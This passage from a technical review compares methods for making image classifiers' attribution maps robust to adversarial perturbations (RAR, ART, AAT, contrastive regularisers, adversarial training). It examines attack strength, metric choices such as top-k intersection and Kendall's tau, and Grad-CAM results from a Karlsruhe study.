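| Both regularisers | 69.5%, 0.81 | 81.5%, 0.72 | 81.0%, 0.35 |
| Contrastive only | 68.0%, 0.80 | 78.8%, 0.70 | 76.6%, 0.32 |
| Weighted change only | 68.4%, 0.81 | 79.1%, 0.70 | 77.9%, 0.32 |
| Both, without weighting by the original score | 68.7%, 0.81 | 79.9%, 0.70 | 79.0%, 0.33 |

Both regularisers together did best on every dataset, and either one alone beat RAR. Lowering the weight of either to 0.7 reduced the intersection on every dataset, by between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points. The consistent direction supports the method, but the differences are small, especially on Flower, whose test set has only 136 images. The tables give no spread across training runs. Since the contrastive term is so small, it would take repeated runs to show that it adds three points on MNIST.

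### Do the maps show the object?

Sarkar and colleagues showed ten people maps from networks trained with adversarial training, RAR and their own method, and asked them to choose the one that was truest to the object.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | RAR | Both regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Flower | 0 | 3 | 7 |

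Only the result for flowers is hard to explain by chance. If everyone had picked at random, a given method would have received seven or more votes about 2% of the time. Nobody chose the adversarially trained network's map for flowers, even though Gali and colleagues treat such maps as the standard of alignment. They report that all ten people in their own study said RAR's maps were not aligned with the object.

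Sarkar and colleagues also compared each method's maps with those of an ordinarily trained network. On flowers, the rank correlation was 0.90 for their method, 0.80 for RAR and 0.72 for adversarial training. They take this as a sign that their training distorts explanations less. But a network that has learned to rely on different features should have different maps, so a high correlation isn't evidence that the new maps are correct.

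Singh and colleagues used a more objective test, finding birds in CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They smoothed the gradient map, fitted a box around its highlighted region and compared this with a hand-drawn box. A success required the overlap to be at least half of the area that the two boxes covered together. With the correct class given, the success rates for a ResNet-50 were:

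| Training | Gradient map | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.2% | 60.4% |
| Adversarial | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| ART | 82.65% | 58.9% |

ART's gain of 32 percentage points over ordinary training shows that its gradients do more than copy the whole photograph, since a box around all of it would often fail. The gain doesn't extend to class activation maps, which combine the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. ART's loss does not shape these maps directly. With a VGG network, ART raised the gradient map's success rate by only four points, from 72.5% to 76.5%.

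On flower images, Singh and colleagues compared the highlighted region with a hand-drawn outline and also required a correct prediction. With IG maps, ART succeeded on 60% of images and ordinary training on 34%. With gradient maps, ART succeeded on 32% and ordinary training on 24%.

These tests measure how well a map covers the object, which may not be what the network uses. Singh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a bird by its beak. An accurate map for that classifier would highlight only the beak, so the box drawn from it would fail the test. ART's higher score could mean that the network has learned to use more of the bird, or that its gradient now highlights parts of the bird that hardly affect the decision.

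## How much do the maps gain against attacks?

Most of the evidence comes from four papers published in 2019 and 2020. Chen and colleagues tested RAR, Singh and colleagues tested ART, and Ivankay and colleagues tested AAT and AdvAAT. Sarkar and colleagues tested their contrastive regulariser (CACR) together with their weighted change regulariser (WACR). All four groups attacked integrated gradients (IG) maps with versions of the iterative feature importance attack (IFIA) and compared the maps before and after the attack.

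Each cell in the table gives top-$k$ intersection, then Kendall's tau. The setup column lists the method whose paper introduced the test, then the network. Sarkar and colleagues reused the RAR and ART setups, so their results appear in the same rows. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Dataset | Setup | Ordinary | Adversarial | Attribution-robust |
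|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | RAR, small CNN | 46.6%, 0.18 | 62.6%, 0.24 | IG-NORM 71.4%, 0.28; IG-SUM-NORM 72.5%, 0.31; CACR + WACR 81.0%, 0.35 |
| MNIST | FAR, small CNN | 43%, 0.10 | 52%, 0.19 | ART 52%, 0.40; AAT 76%, 0.72; AdvAAT 77%, 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | RAR, small CNN | 39.0%, 0.46 | 46.1%, 0.63 | IG-NORM 59.2%, 0.62; IG-SUM-NORM 72.1%, 0.67; CACR + WACR 81.5%, 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FAR, small CNN | 43%, 0.20 | 71%, 0.58 | ART 48%, 0.60; AAT 80%, 0.82; AdvAAT 81%, 0.82 |
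| Traffic signs | RAR, small ResNet | 54.2%, 0.68 | 68.9%, 0.75 | IG-NORM 74.8%, 0.76; IG-SUM-NORM 74.0%, 0.77; CACR + WACR 77.2%, 0.79 |
| Traffic signs | FAR, ResNet | 39%, 0.19 | 72%, 0.64 | AAT 75%, 0.79; AdvAAT 84%, 0.80 |
| Traffic signs | ART, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.7%, 0.76 | 86.1%, 0.88 | ART 92.0%, 0.89; CACR + WACR 92.1%, 0.95 |
| Flower | RAR, small ResNet | 8.1%, 0.50 | 55.9%, 0.78 | IG-NORM 64.7%, 0.76; IG-SUM-NORM 66.3%, 0.80; CACR + WACR 69.5%, 0.81 |
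| Flower | ART, WideResNet-28-10 | 38.2%, 0.56 | 80.8%, 0.84 | ART 79.8%, 0.85; CACR + WACR 95.5%, 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ART, WideResNet-28-10 | 40.3%, 0.49 | 69.0%, 0.72 | ART 92.9%, 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | FAR, ResNet | 17%, −0.02 | 66%, 0.66 | AAT 86%, 0.70; AdvAAT 90%, 0.71 |
| SVHN | ART, WideResNet-40-2 | 60.4%, 0.57 | 39.7%, 0.56 | ART 61.4%, 0.73 |
| Restricted ImageNet | FAR, ResNet | 8%, 0.20 | 81%, 0.78 | ART 92%, 0.86; AAT 91%, 0.78; AdvAAT 90%, 0.79 |

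In the RAR and ART setups, $k$ is 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets. In the FAR setup, $k$ is 50 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 300 for Restricted ImageNet.

Every method beat ordinary training on both measures, usually by a wide margin. On Flower, RAR raised the top-1,000 intersection after an attack from 8.12% to 66.33%. The ordinary network's 8.12% is only slightly above chance, since a Flower image has 128 × 128 pixels and two unrelated rankings of them would share about 6% of their top 1,000.

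RAR and ART lead adversarial training by less than they lead ordinary training. Adversarial training has no term for attributions, yet it achieved about four fifths of RAR's gain on Flower, scoring 55.87%. On CIFAR-10, it achieved a little over half of ART's gain, with ordinary training scoring 40.25%, adversarial training 69.00% and ART 92.90%. Singh and colleagues found that ART kept its CIFAR-10 lead at attack budgets from 2/255 to 12/255, and that its scores varied least from image to image.

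### Weaker claims than they look

IG-SUM-NORM is consistently better than adversarial training at keeping maps stable, but IG-NORM is not, although Chen and colleagues make that claim for their models generally. IG-NORM has a lower tau than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and on Flower (0.759 against 0.778), but a higher top-$k$ intersection on both datasets. This may be because the top-ranked pixels stay stable under IG-NORM while the rest of the ranking changes, which top-$k$ intersection can't detect.

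ART and adversarial training nearly tie on Flower. Adversarial training is one point higher on top-1,000 intersection, and ART is less than 0.01 higher on tau. The test set has only 136 images, so neither difference means much. On SVHN, ART's top-100 intersection is 22 points higher than adversarial training's, but only because adversarial training made the maps less stable than ordinary training did. ART beats ordinary training by one point on top-100 intersection and by a clearer margin on tau.

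The comparison between ART and RAR is the least fair. For traffic signs and Flower, Singh and colleagues printed RAR's published scores beside their own. Chen and colleagues had measured those on a small ResNet, whereas ART used the much larger WideResNet-28-10. On traffic signs, adversarial training scored 17 points higher in ART's setup than in RAR's, a gap as large as ART's apparent lead over IG-NORM.

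It is better to compare each method with adversarial training in its own setup. On traffic signs, IG-NORM then beats adversarial training by 6.0 points and ART beats it by 5.8. On Flower, IG-SUM-NORM is 10.5 points ahead and ART is 1.0 behind. This removes most of the evidence that ART is better than RAR on these two datasets. It doesn't prove that RAR is better, since a larger network with stabler maps leaves less room for improvement.

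The table above leaves out scores that Ivankay and colleagues copied from other papers. On MNIST, they compare AAT's 76% with IG-SUM-NORM's 72%, but AAT's score counts the top 50 pixels and IG-SUM-NORM's counts the top 100, so the four-point gap has no clear meaning. Their comparison with ART on Restricted ImageNet is sounder because they trained ART themselves, and ART did slightly better than either of their own methods.

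Singh and colleagues report means, while Sarkar and colleagues report medians and list ART's means next to them. If an attack left intersections of 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% and 20% on five images, the mean would be 80% and the median 95%. These are almost exactly the scores of ART and CACR + WACR, respectively, on Flower, so the 16-point gap between the two methods could in principle come entirely from the choice of average. On traffic signs, their top-100 intersections are only 0.2 points apart.

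The same doubt applies to the comparison with RAR. Chen and colleagues describe the scores in their table as averages, but their plots show medians. Sarkar and colleagues reprint the table's scores and call them medians.

### The strength of the attack

An attack can miss the worst perturbation, so the true worst-case score can be lower than the published score but never higher. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) criticizes RAR, ART, FAR's methods and several others because none of them guarantees a stable map for every perturbation the budget allows.

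The results therefore depend on how hard the attacker searched. Chen and colleagues ran the attack for 50 rounds on traffic signs and 100 on the other datasets. They attacked every image three times, because parallel computation on a GPU made the results vary, and kept the attempt with the lowest tau. On MNIST, however, their attacker tried to displace the top 200 pixels while the score counted only the top 100, so an attacker who targeted those 100 might have done more damage.

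Ivankay and colleagues used only seven attack steps, with the same settings in training and testing. Together, the steps can move a pixel by up to 1.2 times the budget, enough to reach the limit from the clean image but not to cross from one limit to the other. AAT's scores show that the network learned to withstand this particular search. A longer search, or one from random starting points, could still find perturbations that training didn't cover.

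The attacker's softplus setting matters as well. In Ivankay and colleagues' search, $\beta$ enters only through the stand-in for ReLU's missing second derivative:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}''(z) \approx \beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At $\beta = 1$, a unit with input $z = 1$ contributes 0.20. At $\beta = 50$, it contributes about $10^{-20}$, so only units very close to the kink still guide the search. A very small $\beta$ also fails, because every unit's contribution shrinks towards zero. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Ivankay and colleagues found that top-$k$ intersection changed considerably with $\beta$, and that at extreme values the attack stopped finding good perturbations. They used $\beta = 1$ in their main tests, but one value may not suit every network in a comparison.

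### Starting weights

Ivankay and colleagues also trained MNIST networks using seven schemes for setting the initial random weights, then attacked their saliency maps. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.3% and 99.2%, but the stability of the maps varied.

| Training | Top-$k$ intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9–27% | 0.03–0.20 |
| Adversarial | 11–40% | 0.01–0.55 |
| AAT | 30–39% | 0.18–0.28 |

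AAT was much less sensitive to the starting weights, but which method does better can depend on the scheme. With one scheme, adversarial training kept 40% of the top pixels and AAT 33%. With two others, adversarial training had taus of 0.45 and 0.55, about twice AAT's.

The 29-point spread for adversarial training is larger than most of the leads over it in the main table. Baselines that should be similar also differ between research groups. Adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST scores 46% in Chen and colleagues' test and 71% in Ivankay and colleagues'. The attack and $k$ also differ between these tests, so the starting weights may not be the cause, but a lead of five or ten points over one such baseline is weak evidence.

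### Shifts of a pixel or two

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) extend Ghorbani and colleagues' observation about random noise into a general objection to the usual measures of robustness. In their tests, random perturbations could look as strong as purpose-built attacks because these measures ignore how far importance has moved.

Their alternative, LENS, draws a square window around each top pixel and counts a match anywhere inside it. Let $S_k$ be the top pixels of the clean map, $T_k$ those of the attacked map, and $N_w$ the set of all pixels at most $w$ rows and $w$ columns from a given set. There are two scores:

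$$\frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}$$

The left-hand score is the share of original top pixels with a new top pixel nearby, and the right-hand score is the share of new top pixels with an original top pixel nearby. Both equal ordinary top-$k$ intersection when $w = 0$. Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's attribution score with the average over its window before computing rank correlations.

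For ordinarily trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, top-100 intersection after an attack was near 40%, but over 90% of the original top pixels had a top pixel from the new map within one pixel of them. If allowing one-pixel shifts is the right way to measure damage, training for stability can improve little on ordinary networks for these datasets, and part of the published gains may consist of preventing shifts that no viewer would notice.

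On such small images, though, even unrelated sets of pixels can score high with this window. If two sets of 100 pixels are scattered at random over a 28 × 28 image, about 13% of one set also belongs to the other, but about 71% lies within one pixel of it. A LENS score is also never lower than top-$k$ intersection, so a higher score alone doesn't show that an attack was harmless.

One of Kamath and colleagues' examples from the Flower dataset is less reassuring. The attack left 14% of the top 1,000 pixels in place. Of the original top pixels, 62% had a new one within two pixels, but 60% of the new top pixels were more than two pixels from any original one. Kamath and colleagues say that such changes stay within the object. That may be enough for someone checking whether a classifier looks at the flower, but not for a pathologist who needs to know which part of a tissue sample mattered.

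They also object to measures whose top pixels all fall in one small region when an image has several important parts, and propose choosing top pixels that are more spread out. They found that adversarially trained networks had more robust maps on smaller datasets but not on larger ones.

### Ties in Kendall's tau

Black backgrounds cause a separate problem for tau. With a black baseline, IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's own value, so every black pixel scores exactly zero. About four fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, so roughly 64% of all pixel pairs are tied in the clean map and have no order to preserve. If tau divides by the total number of pairs, it cannot exceed about 0.36, even when every other pair keeps its order.

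If Chen et al. and Sarkar et al. computed tau this way, their MNIST scores of 0.31 and 0.35 are close to the maximum. Some versions of tau correct for ties and have a higher maximum, which might partly explain how Ivankay et al. reached 0.73 on the same dataset.

Published formulas can differ even more. The one in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* counts a pair only if the pixel with the lower index has the higher score in both maps, so an unchanged map would typically score about 0.5.

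### Changes in the network's output

IFIA requires the predicted class to stay the same but allows the class score to change. Kiourti and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025), argue that such a test counts changes in the network as faults of the attribution method. Suppose an attack lowers the class score of a cat image from 12 to 6 and the label remains "cat". If the baseline's score is 0, the IG attributions must add up to 12 before the attack and 6 after it, so an unchanged map would be wrong. A change in ranking may also be correct if the attack weakened the network's response to some parts of the cat more than others.

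Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two inputs as similar only if their class scores are also close:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Here $F_y$ is the score of the predicted class before the softmax. For each test image, a separate generative network is trained on about 1,500 copies of that image so that it produces near-copies. The stability measure is the average distance between the original's map and the near-copies' maps. To test whether the result depends on the classifier, the measure was applied to well-trained and badly trained networks, which on CIFAR-10, for example, had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. It ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, while an older stability measure did not.

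The procedure has three problems. Its examples allow class scores to differ by as much as 5, which is a loose definition of similar output. The generator's loss, as printed, pushes in the wrong direction, because it penalises images whose class score has fallen by *less* than $\delta$. Finally, averaging over generated images does not measure the worst case.

The measure also suits a different purpose, since Kiourti and colleagues want to compare attribution methods independently of the network's robustness. Attribution-robust training changes the network but keeps the attribution method, so a measure that was independent of the network's robustness would miss the effect of training.

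Still, their objection applies to every score in the main table. The targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues addresses it best, since it penalises changes in all the network's outputs and still redraws maps. Singh and colleagues used that attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with another test image's map as each target. ART kept 70.6% of the top pixels, with a tau of 0.65, and adversarial training kept 31.8%, with a tau of 0.36. ART's lead is larger than under IFIA, but its own score is 22 points below the 92.9% it kept there. This suggests that 92.9% was far from the worst case, although the two attacks may not have moved the images equally far.

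### A map that never changes

Ivankay and colleagues define attribution robustness as

$$r = 1 - \max_{\tilde{x}} d\big[S(\tilde{x}),\, S(x)\big]$$

where $S$ is the map and $d$ the difference between two maps. Nothing in this definition requires $S$ to describe the network. Imagine a program that ignores both the image and the classifier and always ranks pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. No attack can change its map, so $d$ is always zero and $r$ is 1. Top-$k$ intersection is 100% and Kendall's tau is 1. The map also gets perfect scores on LENS and on Kiourti and colleagues' measure.

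IG limits this kind of failure because, by completeness, two images with different class scores (relative to the baseline) can't have identical IG maps. Their maps can still rank the pixels identically, and top-$k$ intersection and tau depend only on the rankings. A high score therefore needs a second test that the fixed map would fail.

Sarkar and colleagues' comparison with an ordinarily trained network's maps is one such test. The Spearman rank correlations on the other three datasets put the methods in the same order as on Flower:

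| Dataset | Adversarial training | RAR | CACR + WACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A fixed ranking would generally score poorly here, so the high correlations are evidence against that kind of collapse. The MNIST figures are weak evidence, because any two networks assign zero attribution to the same black pixels.

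Deleting or restoring pixels tests a map against the network it is meant to explain. Joo and colleagues used this kind of test on their own training method, as did Chen, Guo and colleagues. Kiourti and colleagues ran a related test on eight attribution methods. They set random groups of pixels to a baseline value and checked whether the class score fell most for the groups with the highest total attribution. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, ranked second for stability but last on this test. IG ranked low for stability but did better on the test.

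## Does ordinary adversarial training do just as well?

For integrated gradients (IG), attribution-robust training usually kept maps more stable than adversarial training did, though often by a small margin. Hahnemann and colleagues concluded in 2026 that, for Grad-CAM, adversarial training works better and takes less compute. Their results are good evidence that adversarial training protects Grad-CAM maps. It is less clear that it beats penalising map changes, because the penalised networks failed only when they had trained on one kind of attack.

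### Nine defences and several kinds of attacker

Hahnemann and colleagues took three ResNet20 networks for CIFAR-10, each with a clean accuracy of at least 91.57%, and fine-tuned copies of them with nine defences. Three were forms of adversarial training with no term for attribution maps: PGD-AT (the standard procedure of Mądry and colleagues), TRADES and MART. Three more, X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART, added to these a penalty on changes in the Grad-CAM map. The seventh was a version of RAR adapted to Grad-CAM. The last two, CRC and ATEX, don't search for a worst-case perturbation. CRC is Joo and colleagues' combination of cosine and 2-norm penalties under random noise, and ATEX perturbs images at right angles to the gradient.

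The attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and they had different goals:

- change the label and ignore the map, as in an ordinary adversarial attack
- change the label but keep the map, so that the explanation gives no sign of an attack
- keep the label and change the map, which is an attribution attack
- change both, which the paper calls a dual attack

An attacker who targets the map tries to make it either look like a chosen picture, here a square, or as different as possible from the original.

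Hahnemann and colleagues ran each attack for 500 steps of PGD on a weighted sum of a prediction loss and a map loss. They used so many steps because attacks on maps converge slowly. In a preliminary test, accuracy stopped falling early, but the distance to the target map took at least 200 steps to settle. For every defended network, they ran 100 trials to find the most damaging weight and step size.

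The attack's success also depended on the prediction loss. A dual attack that changed the label by raising the cross-entropy produced the square on only 23% of images, even on undefended networks, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and soon outweighs the map loss. Steering each image towards its most probable wrong class instead raised the success rate to 99%.

Seven people judged whether maps looked close to the square. Their majority votes set a threshold on the mean squared difference, below which an attack counts as successful. The fooling rate is the share of attacked maps below that threshold.

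### Adversarial training against RAR and FAR

The table shows what happened when the attacker kept the label and tried to draw the square. The four methods with a map penalty had trained on the same kind of attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% |
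| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| RAR, adapted | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% |

Adversarial training blocked the attack almost completely, with fooling rates that Hahnemann and colleagues round to 0%. RAR and X-PGD-AT, which they treat as equivalent to FAR, did no better than an undefended network.

A low fooling rate shows only that the attacker couldn't draw a square in the map, so attacks without a target are a useful check for other changes. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, these attacks changed an undefended network's map by a mean squared difference of 0.329. After adversarial training the change was between 0.017 and 0.023, but for X-PGD-AT and RAR it was still about 0.30. The adversarially trained networks' maps had an average Pearson correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with the originals. The standard deviation was above 0.2, so some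 maps probably changed much more than average.

X-TRADES complicates the paper's conclusion. It had a fooling rate of 0.2% and a clean accuracy of 88.1%, eight points above the best form of adversarial training. Its predictions were fragile, with an accuracy of 3% under dual attacks, but it was the best defence in the table for someone who cares only about Grad-CAM maps on images whose labels stay the same.

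### Training on the wrong attack

Hahnemann and colleagues also trained each penalised method on the other kinds of attack and tested every combination. Training on dual attacks removed the failure. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the fooling rate when the attacker keeps the label and draws the square.

| Method | Trained on label-keeping attacks | Trained on dual attacks |
|---|---|---|
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0%, 99.9% | 77.8%, 1.3% |
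| RAR, adapted | 87.1%, 98.3% | 82.1%, 0.4% |
| X-MART | 83.5%, 69.2% | 80.4%, 0.0% |
| X-TRADES | 88.1%, 0.2% | 81.4%, 0.0% |

The losses suggest why. X-PGD-AT minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(\tilde x),\, h_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $h_\theta$ is the map of the network in training, $h_{\theta'}$ is the map of the original network, and $d$ is the mean squared difference. A label-keeping attack pushes the image towards its correct class. The first term is then already low, and the network learns little from it about resisting perturbations, so the map penalty has to do all the work. The adapted RAR has the same first term and failed in the same way.

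X-TRADES classifies the clean image instead. Its TRADES term also penalises changes in the output that favour the correct class. X-MART has a similar penalty that shrinks when the network is confident. Its fooling rate was in between. This pattern suggests that steady outputs help keep Grad-CAM steady. It isn't proof, because X-TRADES also penalises differences between its clean maps and the original network's, which the other methods don't do directly.

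None of the original methods combines label-keeping attacks with a classification loss on the attacked image. IG-SUM-NORM and AdvAAT train on something closer to a dual attack, and IG-NORM and AAT compute the classification loss on the clean image. The adapted RAR also penalises a different quantity from the one the 2019 method penalises. The fooling rates of 98% and above are therefore poor evidence that the original RAR and FAR would fail.

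Adversarial training and the penalised methods trained on dual attacks therefore did about equally well against the label-keeping square attack. Three of the four penalised methods had higher clean accuracy than any form of adversarial training, but their accuracy under ordinary adversarial attacks was lower, at 34% to 38% compared with 41% to 49%. When the attacker kept the label and had no target, adversarial training did as well as X-TRADES and X-MART and better than RAR and X-PGD-AT. Even after training on dual attacks, the maps from RAR and X-PGD-AT changed by 0.028 to 0.042, compared with at most 0.023 for adversarial training.

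### Unexpected attacks and targets

A defender usually doesn't know what an attacker wants. Networks trained with a map penalty on any kind of label-changing attack also resisted label-keeping attacks, with fooling rates of at most 1.6%. Training on label-keeping attacks gave much weaker protection against label-changing ones. X-PGD-AT and RAR gained no useful protection from it that could carry over. X-TRADES kept its low fooling rate when the attacker also changed the label, but only when the attacker was aiming for a square map. When a dual attacker instead moved the map as far as possible, the change was 0.068 for X-TRADES trained on label-keeping square attacks and at most 0.020 for X-TRADES trained on label-changing ones. Both are far below the 0.337 for an undefended network.

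To see whether the target picture matters, Hahnemann and colleagues trained networks against dual attacks that highlighted the left half of the image and tested them against attacks that highlighted the right half, then did the reverse. The fooling rate never exceeded 1%, whether or not the training and test targets matched. These attacks may have been weaker than those with the square, since they left accuracy at 49% to 57%, compared with 26% to 30% when networks were trained by the same methods and both trained and tested against the square.

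A defender who uses ordinary adversarial training doesn't have to choose a target. PGD-AT, TRADES and MART trained only on attacks against the prediction, yet their fooling rates under dual attacks were at most 0.1%.

### Time per epoch

On a machine with two RTX 3090 Ti graphics cards, Hahnemann and colleagues found that one pass through the training data took 91 to 96 seconds for adversarial training and 589 to 612 seconds for the methods with a map penalty. Almost all the extra time went into generating attacked images. Adversarial training used seven attack steps per image, while the penalised methods used 200 and had to compute a Grad-CAM map and differentiate it at each step.

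The sixfold gap therefore comes mainly from the longer search. A shorter search would narrow the gap, but it might miss the perturbations that change maps most, because these attacks converge slowly.

The time per epoch can also be misleading. CRC needed only 120 seconds per epoch because it draws random perturbations, but its recommended schedule runs for 200 epochs, or nearly seven hours. Ten epochs of PGD-AT take about 15 minutes. CRC also lost about 15 points of clean accuracy here, although Joo and colleagues had reported a loss of one point. They used different attribution methods and gave settings for ResNet20. Hahnemann and colleagues reused those settings for Grad-CAM without a new search.

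### Why the IG papers found something else

The studies of IG from 2019 to 2021 disagree with the Karlsruhe results mainly on whether an extra term for attributions helps. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement, and the data can distinguish only some of them.

The choice of training attack explains the worst failures. The same penalties on the same architecture worked once the networks had trained on label-changing attacks, so neither Grad-CAM nor a short training schedule can fully explain a fooling rate of 99.9%. It is harder to tell whether label-keeping training could have worked with better settings. Hahnemann and colleagues report that they found satisfactory settings for it only with X-TRADES. They ran 30 search trials each for X-PGD-AT and RAR, and 60 for X-TRADES because it has more weights to tune.

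Undertraining could explain smaller differences. The penalised methods used batches of 1,000 images, while the others used batches of 128. The paper's main text gives the length of penalised training as three epochs, plus three more for promising settings, but its appendix gives it as ten. With 40,000 training images, a penalised network would get 120 weight updates in three epochs or 400 in ten, compared with about 3,100 for PGD-AT.

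X-PGD-AT's results on prediction-only attacks fit this explanation. Its clean accuracy was 69.6% and its accuracy under attack was 41.0%, compared with 76.1% and 45.5% for PGD-AT. If the map penalty had simply moved the network along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, one of these figures should have been higher than PGD-AT's. But the two methods differ in learning rate as well as in the penalty, so only a run with matched schedules could settle whether the explanation is right.

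Attack strength may also have affected the results. The attacks in the IG papers used between seven and 200 steps, most of them fewer than the 200 that the Karlsruhe attacks needed to converge. Stronger attacks might have narrowed or widened the lead of attribution-robust training. The Karlsruhe study doesn't repeat its comparison with shorter attacks, and an attack on IG may not need the same number of steps as one on Grad-CAM.

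The attribution method itself may matter most. ResNet20 averages each feature map in its last convolutional layer and passes the averages to a single linear layer. Let $a_{k,i}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at position $i$, out of $n$ positions, and let $v_k$ be the linear layer's weight for the class. The class score is then

$$f = b + \sum_k v_k\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} a_{k,i}$$

The derivative of $f$ with respect to any activation in feature map $k$ is $v_k/n$, a constant. Before any negative values become zero, Grad-CAM therefore gives position $i$ the score

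$$h_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k v_k\, a_{k,i}$$

These scores add up to $f - b$, so for this architecture, Grad-CAM divides the class score among positions. Its map depends on the activations, whereas IG and saliency maps depend on the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which can change sharply even when the activations barely change.

Adversarial training trains a network to keep its outputs steady, which plausibly steadies the activations behind them too. It has less direct control over gradients, so an attribution penalty has more room to improve those. Hahnemann and colleagues differentiate the class probability instead of the score, which brings in the other classes' weights and the predicted probabilities but still no derivative through the convolutional layers. The argument fits both sets of results, but testing it would require IG and Grad-CAM attacks on the same networks,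 and the study covers only Grad-CAM.

### A weaker result for TRADES

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, give a reason for caution about adversarial training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, raising the weight of its robustness term from 0 to 10, and then tried to make each image's attribution map look like another image's. They tested 22,350 pairs drawn from 150 images spread across ten clusters.

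The attack closed about the same share of the distance between a map and its target with or without TRADES. It closed 40% on the ordinary network (weight 0) and 38% on the most robust one (weight 10). In units of $10^{-7}$, the distance fell from 10.4 to 6.2 on the ordinary network and from 18.6 to 11.6 on the robust one. The robust network's maps ended further from their targets, but they had also started further away, and the attack moved them more in absolute terms. Chen, Huang and colleagues do not credit TRADES with more robust maps.

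This looks very different from the Karlsruhe result, in which TRADES lowered the fooling rate from 99.8% to 0.3%. The attack here seems to have been much weaker, since it closed less than half the gap to the target even on an undefended network, so it can't show how well TRADES protects against a strong attack. The result also shows why a study should report the initial distance to the target as well as the final one, since a defence can increase the final distance just by making different images' maps less alike.

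### Sparser maps that favour the object

Adversarial training also changes the maps of unattacked images. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) trained networks with two ordinary optimisers and two forms of adversarial training, then compared their maps under six attribution methods (*Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*). Maps from the two adversarially trained networks agreed with each other much more than maps from the two ordinary networks did. The adversarially trained networks' maps agreed only weakly with the ordinary networks' maps.

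In the Karlsruhe experiments, clean maps before and after adversarial training had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 to 0.78. The higher agreement may come from fine-tuning an existing network instead of training a new one, though the two studies also used different correlation measures. Either way, a user who switches to an adversarially trained network gets more stable explanations, but they explain a somewhat different classifier.

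To find out where the importance went, Santos and colleagues outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photographs and divided the average attribution inside the outline by the average outside it. PGD training raised this ratio for every attribution method except guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive contributions. In the IG maps, it mainly lowered the background's scores. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to backgrounds. Santos and colleagues acknowledge this apparently contrary result but point out that it lacked uncertainty estimates.

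Adversarial training also makes the maps sparser, meaning fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. Chalasani and colleagues (2020) measured this with the Gini index, according to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), which repeats the measurement on 1,000 test images per dataset. The index is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a single pixel has all the attribution. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised it from 0.49 to 0.68 for saliency maps and from 0.61 to 0.71 for IG. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gains were only 0.02 and 0.03.

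Sparser maps are easier to read, but they could leave out pixels that the network uses. The same paper checked this by removing the pixels ranked highest by the map, filling the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and measuring how far performance fell. A larger fall gives a higher score and means that the map had found pixels that mattered. For IG, adversarial training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. The sparser maps were therefore a better guide to what the network relied on, at least on the two photographic datasets.

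### Smoothing the feature maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also reports a drawback of adversarial training and proposes a remedy that needs no attribution penalty. The drawback concerns relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in a map $\phi$ with the change in the class scores $z$:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

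The maximum in ROS covers nearby images with the same predicted label, and a lower ROS is better. Adversarial training made ROS worse on all three datasets. For saliency maps, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10.

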